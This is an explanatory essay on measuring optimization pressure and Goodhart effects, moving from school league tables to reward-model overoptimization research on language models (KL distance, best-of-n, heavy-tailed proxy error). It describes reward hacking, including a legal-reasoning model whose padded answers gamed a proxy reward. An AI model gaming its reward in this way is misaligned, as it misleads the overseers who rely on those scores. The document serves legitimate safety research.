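# Measuring Optimization Pressure on a Society-Wide Metric

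## Proxies, targets and the horizontal axis

Optimization pressure is a loose term for how hard people, organisations or machines try to raise a number, such as a school's test results, a scientist's citation count or the minutes that viewers spend on a video site. Such a number is usually a proxy for a target that is harder to measure. When many parties try to raise a proxy at once, it can go up while the target stays the same or gets worse. Researchers who train AI systems have plotted this gap between proxy and target in the laboratory, with a measure of how much optimization has taken place on the horizontal axis. There is no agreed measure of this kind for a whole society.

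### Test scores and learning

A hypothetical country tests every pupil at age eleven and publishes each school's average score. Parents use the scores to choose schools, inspectors visit the lowest-scoring schools, and head teachers keep or lose their jobs partly based on them. The score is the proxy, the measured quantity that people optimize. The target is pupils' learning, which the ministry introduced the test to measure. The gap is how far the target falls short of what the proxy suggests.

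Suppose that before the tables came in, long and careful assessments of a small sample showed that pupils who scored 10 points higher had learned about half a year more. Five years later, the national average is up by 20 points, which would mean an extra year of learning if the old relation still held. The ministry repeats the careful assessments and finds an extra four months. Pupils did learn more than before, but the gap between the learning implied by their scores and the learning found by the assessments is eight months.

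Better teaching produced some of the 20 points. Schools may have gained others by concentrating on pupils just below a grade boundary, as English schools did when the number of passes at grade C counted in their favour. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes two other ways to raise scores. A teacher can train pupils in taking tests generally, which weakens the link between one test score and another, or can simply change the marks, which adds nothing to learning. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also starts with test scores as a proxy for education, then adds step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research.

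### Goodhart's law and the word "pressure"

The best-known statement about such gaps comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each tended to choose the measure of it that had kept the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen to control. He stated this as a general law at a 1975 conference in Sydney, saying that any "observed statistical regularity" will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

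Goodhart's sentence uses the word "pressure" without defining it or giving it a unit. He had little reason to do either, because he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for that line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. His evidence was a comparison between measures that a central bank had targeted and measures that it had not, which required knowing only whether each measure had been targeted.

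Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Her "target" is the number that people aim at, so in the school case it is the test score (the proxy), not the learning behind it. This version no longer mentions "pressure". It treats being a target as all or nothing, so it does not distinguish a school that glances at its results from one that has reorganised its whole timetable around them.

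A third classic statement does involve degrees. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it will attract corruption and distort what it was supposed to monitor. One could in principle plot this relation with use in decisions on the horizontal axis, but Campbell doesn't say how to measure use. Manheim and Garrabrant, who compare the old formulations, remark that none of their terms was ever formally defined.

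### Overoptimization curves

An overoptimization curve plots proxy and target, or the gap between them, against some measure of how hard someone has optimized the proxy. Later work most often starts from the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized a language model's answers against a reward model, which is a learned stand-in for human raters, and used a second, larger reward model in place of the humans. As optimization went on, the proxy's score kept climbing while the larger model's score rose and then fell. They interpreted the gap between the two curves as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward.

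Researchers have taken a good deal of care over the vertical axis of such plots. Neth's treatment is a clear case. It distinguishes two losses from maximizing a proxy. The ideal loss compares the outcome with the best that anyone could have achieved, and the actual loss compares it with the state of things at the start. A small model of Neth's has two features, x and y, which matter equally, so that true value is x + y. The proxy counts only x. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. (Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but learning that a test covers and learning that it leaves out would serve as well.)

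The best attainable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25, so the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss depends on the starting point. Maximizing the proxy lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 when starting from x = y = 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when starting from x = y = 2.

Neth labels the horizontal axis of the diagram "optimization power" but does not define the term. In the underlying model, the world passes through a sequence of states that ends where the proxy is highest, and Neth assumes nothing about the path or the speed. Neth can therefore prove that, under stated conditions, optimizing the proxy does harm in the long run, but cannot say how quickly.

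*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of AI models for legal reasoning, shows the same imbalance in an experimental setting. It offers two purpose-built measures of how far proxy and target have come apart:

- The correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window. It stays near 1 while the proxy is healthy and drifts towards 0 or below as the proxy fails.
- The rise in proxy reward since the start, minus the rise in true reward multiplied by a constant. The researchers estimate the constant from the first tenth of the run, when they assume that the two rewards move in step.

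Both measures run against the plain count of training steps.

Researchers have probably neglected the horizontal axis because in a laboratory they can set it directly. As long as an experiment concerns one machine and one method, whatever setting the experimenter varies is an adequate measure.

### When the optimizer is a society

A language model has a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each possible answer, and an experimenter can compare the policy before and after training. A school system has no single policy to compare, because thousands of head teachers, tutors, textbook publishers and parents act on the test score with different means and for different reasons. A tutoring company may work full time on raising the score while a nearby school barely considers it.

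A school system also has no training run. There is no count of the times schools adjust to the test, and the ministry cannot restart from the year the first tables were published and try milder inspections. The ministry may also rewrite the test while schools are still adjusting to it.

The starting point is also missing. Schools had reputations and cared about examinations long before anyone published averages, so even the oldest results on file come from a system under some pressure. In Neth's small model, the same final state was a loss from one starting point and a gain from the other. A ministry that does not know where its schools began therefore cannot tell whether their current state is a loss or a gain.

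Several parties within the system put pressure on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant treat separately the case in which an agent selects on a metric knowing that a regulator will also select on it. The two pressures may not combine in a simple way. The regulator may also have a stake in the result. According to Goodhart, authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may not intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the figures.

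Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization of a general-purpose AI system turns harmful. Looking for such a point in a society first requires a way to measure the amount of optimization, which is the horizontal axis. The problem becomes more pressing as machines take over work that people used to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that where economies, states and cultures already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do, and so move outcomes further from what people want.

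### Effort and displacement

"How hard has this number been pushed?" can mean two things. Effort is what goes into optimization, such as incentives, search, computing power and people. Displacement is what optimization achieves, or how far outcomes have moved from where they would otherwise be. They often rise together, but they can also come apart:

- Every pupil in a school already passes. The school doubles its coaching, and the pass rate stays at 100 per cent.
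- A clerk stops counting absent pupils as zeros. The job takes an afternoon, and the school's average jumps by five points.

A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes nearly the same distinction. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how improbable so good an outcome would have been by chance, expressed in bits. The commenter calls this "power", which can be observed without knowing how the optimizer searches, and contrasts it with "effort", which depends heavily on the searcher and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources each uses. The commenter adds that people sometimes call effort "pressure". Another reader of the post imagines a machine whose only aim is to keep a certain coin from coming up heads on its next toss. It could vaporise the coin, then build a structure around a star to power endless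 checks that the coin is gone, and it would still score no more than about one bit on Yudkowsky's measure. Even people who work with the measure have not always been clear about the distinction. When somebody asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether an agreed definition existed, one participant dismissed Yudkowsky's as of little practical use, and another replied that it already accounted for resources such as memory.

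A formula makes the separation exact. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that chooses a probability distribution over its possible policies so as to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL distance from the starting distribution),

where KL distance is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The paper interprets λ as optimization pressure. It works as an effort setting, since it fixes how much the agent cares about the proxy, while the second term records displacement. If all the policies earn the same proxy reward, the agent does best by staying where it started, and λ can be a million without moving anything. Now let there be two policies, equally likely at the start, one of which earns 100 points more than the other. A λ of only 0.1 then shifts more than 99.99 per cent of the probability to the better-paid one.

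Other writers use "pressure" for different quantities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a limit on KL distance "optimization effort" and also describe it as constraining "optimization pressure", although KL distance is a displacement. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic example of selection pressure, the regulator applies a cutoff, permitting only states in which the metric reaches some value c. Neth expects pressure on AI systems to grow with the computing power used to train them. Each usage is harmless within its own model, but applying one model's conclusion about "strong pressure" to a school system causes problems, because a high cutoff, a large computing budget and a large shift in results are three separate facts there.

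### What an axis should do

A good horizontal axis for a society-wide metric would have five properties.

- It rises when optimizers try harder. If schools double their coaching, the reading should go up.
- Somebody can observe it, from records that exist or that a ministry could reasonably collect.
- Its definition does not mention the gap. If "high pressure" just means "enough to break the proxy", then Goodhart's law is true by definition and predicts nothing.
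- It is comparable across metrics and methods, so that a given reading means about the same for test scores as for citations, and for human tutors as for software.
- It is route-independent, which means that different ways of reaching the same value produce the same gap. An axis fails here if schools can reach one reading either by teaching more algebra or by altering marks.

These demands conflict. Effort measures meet the opening requirement almost automatically, but an hour of coaching counts as the same effort whether pupils spend it on fractions or on guessing techniques, so there is little reason to expect these measures to be route-independent. Displacement measures miss the effort of a school that coaches intensively when its pass rate is already 100 per cent. They are not reliably route-independent either. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance, one such measure, should not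 be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

The main candidates sort as follows.

| Candidate axis | Kind | In the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a baseline | Displacement | How far results have moved from what they would be if nobody worked on the score |
| Selection strength | Effort | How much a head teacher's job or a school's intake depends on the score |
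| Computing power | Effort | Machine time that test-preparation software uses |
| Number of optimizing agents | Effort | Schools, tutors and companies that work on the score |
| Adoption share | Effort | Fraction of schools that use a given test-preparation program |
| Elapsed time | Neither | Years since the first published tables |

Time belongs to neither kind because it passes whether or not anyone is trying or anything has moved. It is also the only quantity in the table that a ministry can measure with just a calendar.

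## KL distance and training steps in laboratory curves

Laboratory studies usually plot overoptimization against KL distance from the model before training, though some use the number of training steps instead. The two measures are closely related within a single training method, but KL distance is a poor way to compare different methods.

### Definition and units

Let Q be the baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome x before anyone optimizes, and let P be the distribution afterwards. The KL distance is

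KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model gives long answers half the time and short answers otherwise. After training, it gives long answers 90 per cent of the time. Its KL distance from the original model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. A model that always gave long answers would be ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) from the original, the maximum when the original model gives two equally likely outcomes. KL depends on the direction of the change, unlike ordinary distance, so going from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives 0.51 nats.

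A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the KL distance for a whole answer is the sum of the distances at each token, a step that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use in one of their proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over an answer of 200 tokens, so a reported KL value means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per answer. Researchers also estimate KL in different ways. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) computes it at each token position and discusses alternative approximations, one of which is biased and approximates a different divergence.

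### Gold and proxy reward models

Plotting an overoptimization curve requires measuring the target at every point, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels.

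The experimenters optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the model's parameters step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

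best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

where R is the gold score. The coefficient α governs the initial climb and β the later decline, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when KL was 6.25 nats and return to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the researchers doubt that it holds near the starting point.

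The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good for this field. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction with an experiment up to n = 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with proxy size, and the gold score declined more gently with larger proxies. When they repeated the experiment with language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. This modest test supports comparing KL distances within one method. The researchers did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their equations describe the gold score but not the gap.

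### The best-of-n formula

Nobody has to measure KL distance in a best-of-n experiment, because a standard formula gives it:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats. Multiplying the number of candidates by 60 adds only about 4 nats, a pattern that also matters for computing power.

The formula comes from ranking all answers by proxy score and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers usually falls near the top, with probability density n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

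This derivation does not depend on the quality of the proxy. An experimenter who drew 1,000 answers and kept the alphabetically first one would also produce a KL distance of about 5.9 nats. For best-of-n, plotting against KL only rescales the n axis, so the number of answers drawn, which is a setting for effort, appears on the plot as a distance moved.

The formula also assumes that the same answer rarely appears twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound on the true KL distance, not the exact value, as many papers had stated. Its simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one of which earns a reward. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true distance cannot exceed ln 2.

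They showed that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. Long answers can meet that condition, but short ones may not. For example, Gao and colleagues used a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and one sampled answer was "A sponge". If a model gave that answer one time in a hundred, the product would already reach 1 at n = 10. A pass-or-fail exam result fails the condition even more clearly, which is one reason KL for whole populations needs separate treatment.

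### Training steps

Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Plots against steps and against d have much the same shape, which is part of the reason for using d.

The squaring follows from the KL formula. If a model shifts from 50/50 to 51/49 between two answers, the KL distance is about 0.0002 nats. Shifting twice as far, to 52/48, gives about 0.0008 nats, four times as much. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this property to explain why reward rose almost linearly with the square root of KL in their training runs. For small changes to a model, reward should grow in proportion to the change and KL in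 proportion to its square. They took the straight line as a sign that the model's overall change stayed small for most of training.

The relation between steps and KL depends on the settings of the run. Many training methods subtract a multiple of KL from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. With a strong enough penalty, KL levels off while the step count keeps rising, so a long stretch of training takes up almost no width on a plot against KL. Gao and colleagues also found that after the same number of steps, their larger language model had a smaller KL distance from its starting point than the smaller one.

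Laboratories differ in how much they restrain KL. Bai and colleagues multiplied KL by only 0.001, and since it typically stayed below 100 nats, the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models that reason at length before answering, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models can move far from their starting point anyway.

A less obvious problem with the KL axis is that KL distance can predict the gold score without predicting the gap between the proxy and gold scores. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. But at the same KL distance, the proxy score was higher with a penalty than without one, which made the gap larger, even though both sets of runs used reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues warn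 that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

### Why KL is not a general measure of optimization

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL, partly because their own two methods behaved so differently. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. Best-of-n can only choose among the original model's answers, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and the distance from the original builds up much faster. Two optimizers at 10 nats of KL can therefore be at very different points on their curves.

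Some changes raise KL without affecting the proxy or the target. Suppose a model moves from 50/50 to 90/10 on each of ten independent choices between British and American spelling. By the earlier calculation, this is a move of about 3.7 nats, roughly as far as best-of-107. If neither the proxy nor the gold model is sensitive to spelling, both scores stay the same. Conversely, a very small change in the right place can alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

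Gao and colleagues therefore tried the proxy score itself as the horizontal axis, because both methods directly raise it. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike on this axis. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, so the gap between its proxy and gold scores was wider. It later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

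An advantage of plotting against the proxy score is that a simple model predicts the plot's shape. If the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise are both normally distributed, the expected target rises in a straight line with the proxy, with a slope equal to the target's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy brings half a point of target, and the gap widens steadily. The target never falls in this model, but the gold scores did, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else was involved. They attributed most of the decline to proxies failing on answers unlike those they were trained on.

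As a general axis for optimization pressure, the proxy score does not distinguish between different routes to the same rise, which can come from better teaching or from altered marks. There is also no fixed rate for converting points on a reading test into citations or minutes of watch time.

### How the outcome depends on the quality of the proxy

Even for one method, a KL distance does not determine the result unless the proxy is held fixed. Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) asked how the best attainable gold score depends on M, the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy, as well as on K, the limit on KL distance. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. They proved that the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

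σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The smaller of the KL limit and the logarithm sets the ceiling on the gain. If we take p = 1 for simplicity, the logarithm is about 7.1 for 600 comparisons and about 13.3 for 300,000. An optimizer with a KL limit of 10 nats could therefore gain at most 3.8σ in the first case and 4.5σ in the second. With only 600 comparisons, raising the limit from 10 to 20 nats would not raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound.

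Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve, the square root of ln M, with an R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) of 0.992. A straight line in ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, while a straight line in M reached only 0.571. A statistical test could not distinguish the two ln M fits for that proxy, but it favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise.

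These results support the data half of the formula more directly than the rule about taking the smaller of K and ln M, because the researchers looked for the best n at each M. They cover the height of the peak but not the decline beyond it. Another optimization method, reweighting sampled answers by their proxy scores, gave similar results, but Aouad and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on a live model or use human raters.

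Gao and colleagues calculated a related result for a laboratory that replaces its proxy during training. If the laboratory trains a fresh reward model k times, at equally spaced values of d, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. Two runs could cover the same total distance and end with different scores because one updated its proxy more often. The calculation assumes that distances in d add up from one round to the next, and the researchers did not test it experimentally.

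### Large effects at small KL distances

The legal-reasoning study *Better Call Reward* reports a fall in accuracy at very small KL values. Its proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 yes-or-no questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33, while the reported KL rose from 0.00093 to 0.00725.

The paper describes these KL values as logged figures from training batches and does not state whether they are per token or per whole answer. Pinsker's inequality helps to narrow this down, because it limits the difference in any event's probability between two distributions to √(KL/2). If 0.00725 nats were the distance for whole answers, the trained model's accuracy could differ from the original's by at most 6 percentage points, and the two checkpoints could differ from each other by at most about 8. The observed fall was 17 points, although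 with only 84 questions, chance could account for some of the difference.

The 17-point fall in accuracy is easier to explain if the KL figure of 0.00725 nats is per token. Answers averaged 136 tokens early in the run, so the distance would be about 1 nat per answer. That is modest, about the same as best-of-6, but large enough to allow the fall. The study is therefore weak evidence that accuracy can collapse at almost no distance from the baseline. It is better evidence that KL values should be reported with their unit.

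Later in the same run, a change in one feature did have a large effect. The prompt required the answer to be on the last line, and each response was limited to 256 tokens. Because the proxy rewarded longer text, responses grew until they filled the limit, and on a larger set of 320 questions the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent. Overall accuracy fell to 0.072, mostly because the answer was missing. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or the limit had cut the answer off.

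Kwa and colleagues proved that the gap can be enormous even at a very small KL distance if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, for any proxy score and any KL distance above zero, some policy stays within that distance and averages at least that score.

Suppose the probability that the proxy's error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t above 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of one in 10^18. An optimizer that raises that probability to one in 10,000, without changing the relative probabilities of the outcomes that produce such errors, increases the average error by about 150 points. The KL distance is only about 0.003 nats, because the model behaves as before 9,999 times in 10,000. If the target itself has no heavy tail, a distance this small can hardly change its average, so the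 gap between proxy and target grows by about 150 points with almost no movement along the KL axis.

A limit on KL is more useful when errors are light-tailed. If errors are normally distributed, for instance, it also limits how much an optimizer can raise the average error. Kwa and colleagues showed that if error and target are independent and both light-tailed, and the target has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the target arbitrarily large. They note that this result is hard to reconcile with the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They favor the explanation that error and target are not independent, so answers that exploit the proxy also tend to be worse.

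Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for inputs that one of the models scored unusually highly. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL distance of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so for that model the danger was remote. They add that their proof shows only that harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. This kind of failure is impossible for a proxy with a fixed maximum, such as an exam marked out of 100, but citation and view counts have no such maximum.

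### Chi-squared divergence

The heavy-tail example works because KL depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 ).

For the model that moved from 50/50 to 90/10, chi-squared is 0.64, not far from the KL distance of 0.37. In the heavy-tail example, chi-squared is about 10 billion, while the KL distance is only 0.003. Making a nearly impossible outcome merely rare can therefore increase chi-squared enormously while barely increasing the KL distance.

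Laidlaw and colleagues used this measure to derive a guarantee. Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation r under the original policy. After optimization,

(true gain) ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ],

where each gain is in standard deviations under the original policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and chi-squared is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If chi-squared is 16 for the same proxy gain, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the true reward may have fallen. The bound thus needs two readings, displacement and proxy gain, plus an estimate of r from before the optimization began.

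The guarantee also requires comparing what Laidlaw and colleagues call the occupancy measure, meaning the situations and actions that actually occur over time. KL penalties for language models usually compare only the actions chosen in each situation. Their clearest example of the difference is a simulated insulin controller whose proxy includes the cost of insulin. The optimized controller gave only slightly less insulin at each decision, so its actions stayed close to the original controller's, but over time patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

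They tested the alternatives as penalties during training, and the results for the insulin controller were:

| Penalty | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Original controller, no training | −72.6 |

Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy made most of the difference, and switching from KL to chi-squared made very little. In the language-model experiment, where comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, the median score was 16.94 with chi-squared, 16.81 with KL and 16.37 for the untrained model. KL did better than chi-squared in one version of a simulated pandemic. The experiments used KL and chi-squared as penalties, not as plot axes, so they don't show whether best-of-n and reinforcement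 learning would fall on one curve if plotted against chi-squared.

### Pressure as a training setting

An axis can also show a setting the experimenter chooses instead of how far the model moves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines optimization pressure as e^(−α), where α is the strength of regularization, a term in training that favours random behaviour. This α is unrelated to the α in Gao and colleagues' curves. Pressure is close to 0 when α is very large and the agent acts almost at random, and it approaches 1 as α approaches 0 and the agent maximizes the proxy outright.

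This effort axis has a fixed beginning and end, which makes runs easy to plot together, but it depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as halving α, so a run at a pressure of 0.50 becomes equivalent to one at 0.71. Before measuring any loss, Karwowski and colleagues rescale proxy and true returns to run from 0 to 1, which requires knowing the best and worst attainable results.

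They varied the pressure in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems, with proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward was lower at full pressure than at some earlier point. This figure depends on the mix of environments and on how close the proxies were to the true reward, so it is not an estimate of how often real metrics fail. True reward often kept rising all the way to full pressure, so a poor proxy need not produce the familiar rise and fall.

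They explain this geometrically. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction through it. An optimizer that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward, as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the surface, which may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

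Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule that guarantees no decline, given an upper limit on the angle. The rule tracks how much proxy reward the optimizer gains per unit of distance moved in the space of occupancy measures, and stops optimization once that rate falls below a threshold set by the angle. It does not use e^(−α). The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it often stopped too soon and lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

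## Measuring how far a society has moved from its baseline

A laboratory can measure how far a language model has moved because it keeps a copy of the model from before training. Doing the same for a society requires assuming that there is a set of possible outcomes, that there is a baseline distribution over them, and that optimization caused the movement away from that baseline.

### Bits of optimization

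Yudkowsky's bits of optimization need only a set of outcomes and a ranking from worst to best:

bits = −log₂( number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached / number of all outcomes ).

The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would score 3 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target would score about 20.

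Counting outcomes works only if they are all equally likely. Otherwise, the post uses the probability of doing at least this well under a default distribution, meaning what would happen without any action. If a quarter of schools would average 60 marks or more without anyone trying to raise the score, an average of exactly 60 counts as 2 bits.

A system scores above zero on average even when nobody has optimized it. With eight equally likely outcomes, a random draw scores an average of 1.09 bits. A ministry that calculated bits for each of its schools would therefore find about one bit of apparent optimization per school, even if nobody had tried to raise marks.

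The score also depends on how the outcomes are described. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky notes that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make any kind of vehicle. At that level of detail, every working school is an extremely improbable arrangement of people and furniture, and coaching for a test adds a negligible amount to the score. If the outcomes are instead average marks in whole numbers from 0 to 100, all counted equally, even a perfect average scores only 6.7 bits.

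One reader of these posts objected that what a car-maker can build depends on the surrounding economy. The reader might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a hand-carried litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was a reason to speak of "optimization processes" rather than single optimizers, since a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". His reply works for a society-wide metric, where the whole society is the optimizer, but it doesn't show how to divide the bits of optimization among schools, tutors and publishers.

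A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco, so their optimisation scores are vastly different. The reader also pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution that makes tacos rarer in deserts would account for this, but the reader called finding such a distribution "the entire problem".

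A low probability under the baseline is also weak evidence of optimization. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that if any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without one. If every effective tutoring programme raises scores by 20 points, a surprising rise of 3 points probably has another cause, such as an easier test.

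Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems, and offers his measure as an ideal to approximate. The measure also doesn't show how much better one solution is than another. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* objected that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than another and only slightly better.

### Keeping the top fraction

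Bits are more useful when a mathematical model connects them to the target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) represents optimization as scoring a large set of candidates on the proxy and keeping the top fraction q. This corresponds to −log₂ q bits, so keeping the top quarter is 2 bits and keeping the top 1 per cent is 6.6 bits. Several of the paper's graphs have this quantity on the horizontal axis.

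In this setting, the number of bits equals the KL distance. Selection makes each surviving candidate 1/q times as likely as before, so the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one is −log₂ q. The KL distance is the average of this logarithm over the surviving candidates, so it is also −log₂ q.

In the model, the proxy is the target plus an error independent of the target. How the target changes as q shrinks depends on the tails of the target and error distributions. A tail can be heavy, as in a power law, or thin, as in a normal distribution.

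| Target | Error | Average target among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though proxy and target become less correlated |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

The fall in the third row occurs because, when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Candidates with low target values need larger errors to reach the cutoff, so those that reach it tend to overshoot by more. The highest proxy scores therefore go disproportionately to poor candidates. With an extreme cutoff, selection depends almost entirely on the error, and the selected candidates are no better than a random sample.

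For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's. If the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction is the top 49 per cent, or about 1 bit. With a correlation of 0.99, it is the top 14 per cent, or 2.8 bits. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995.

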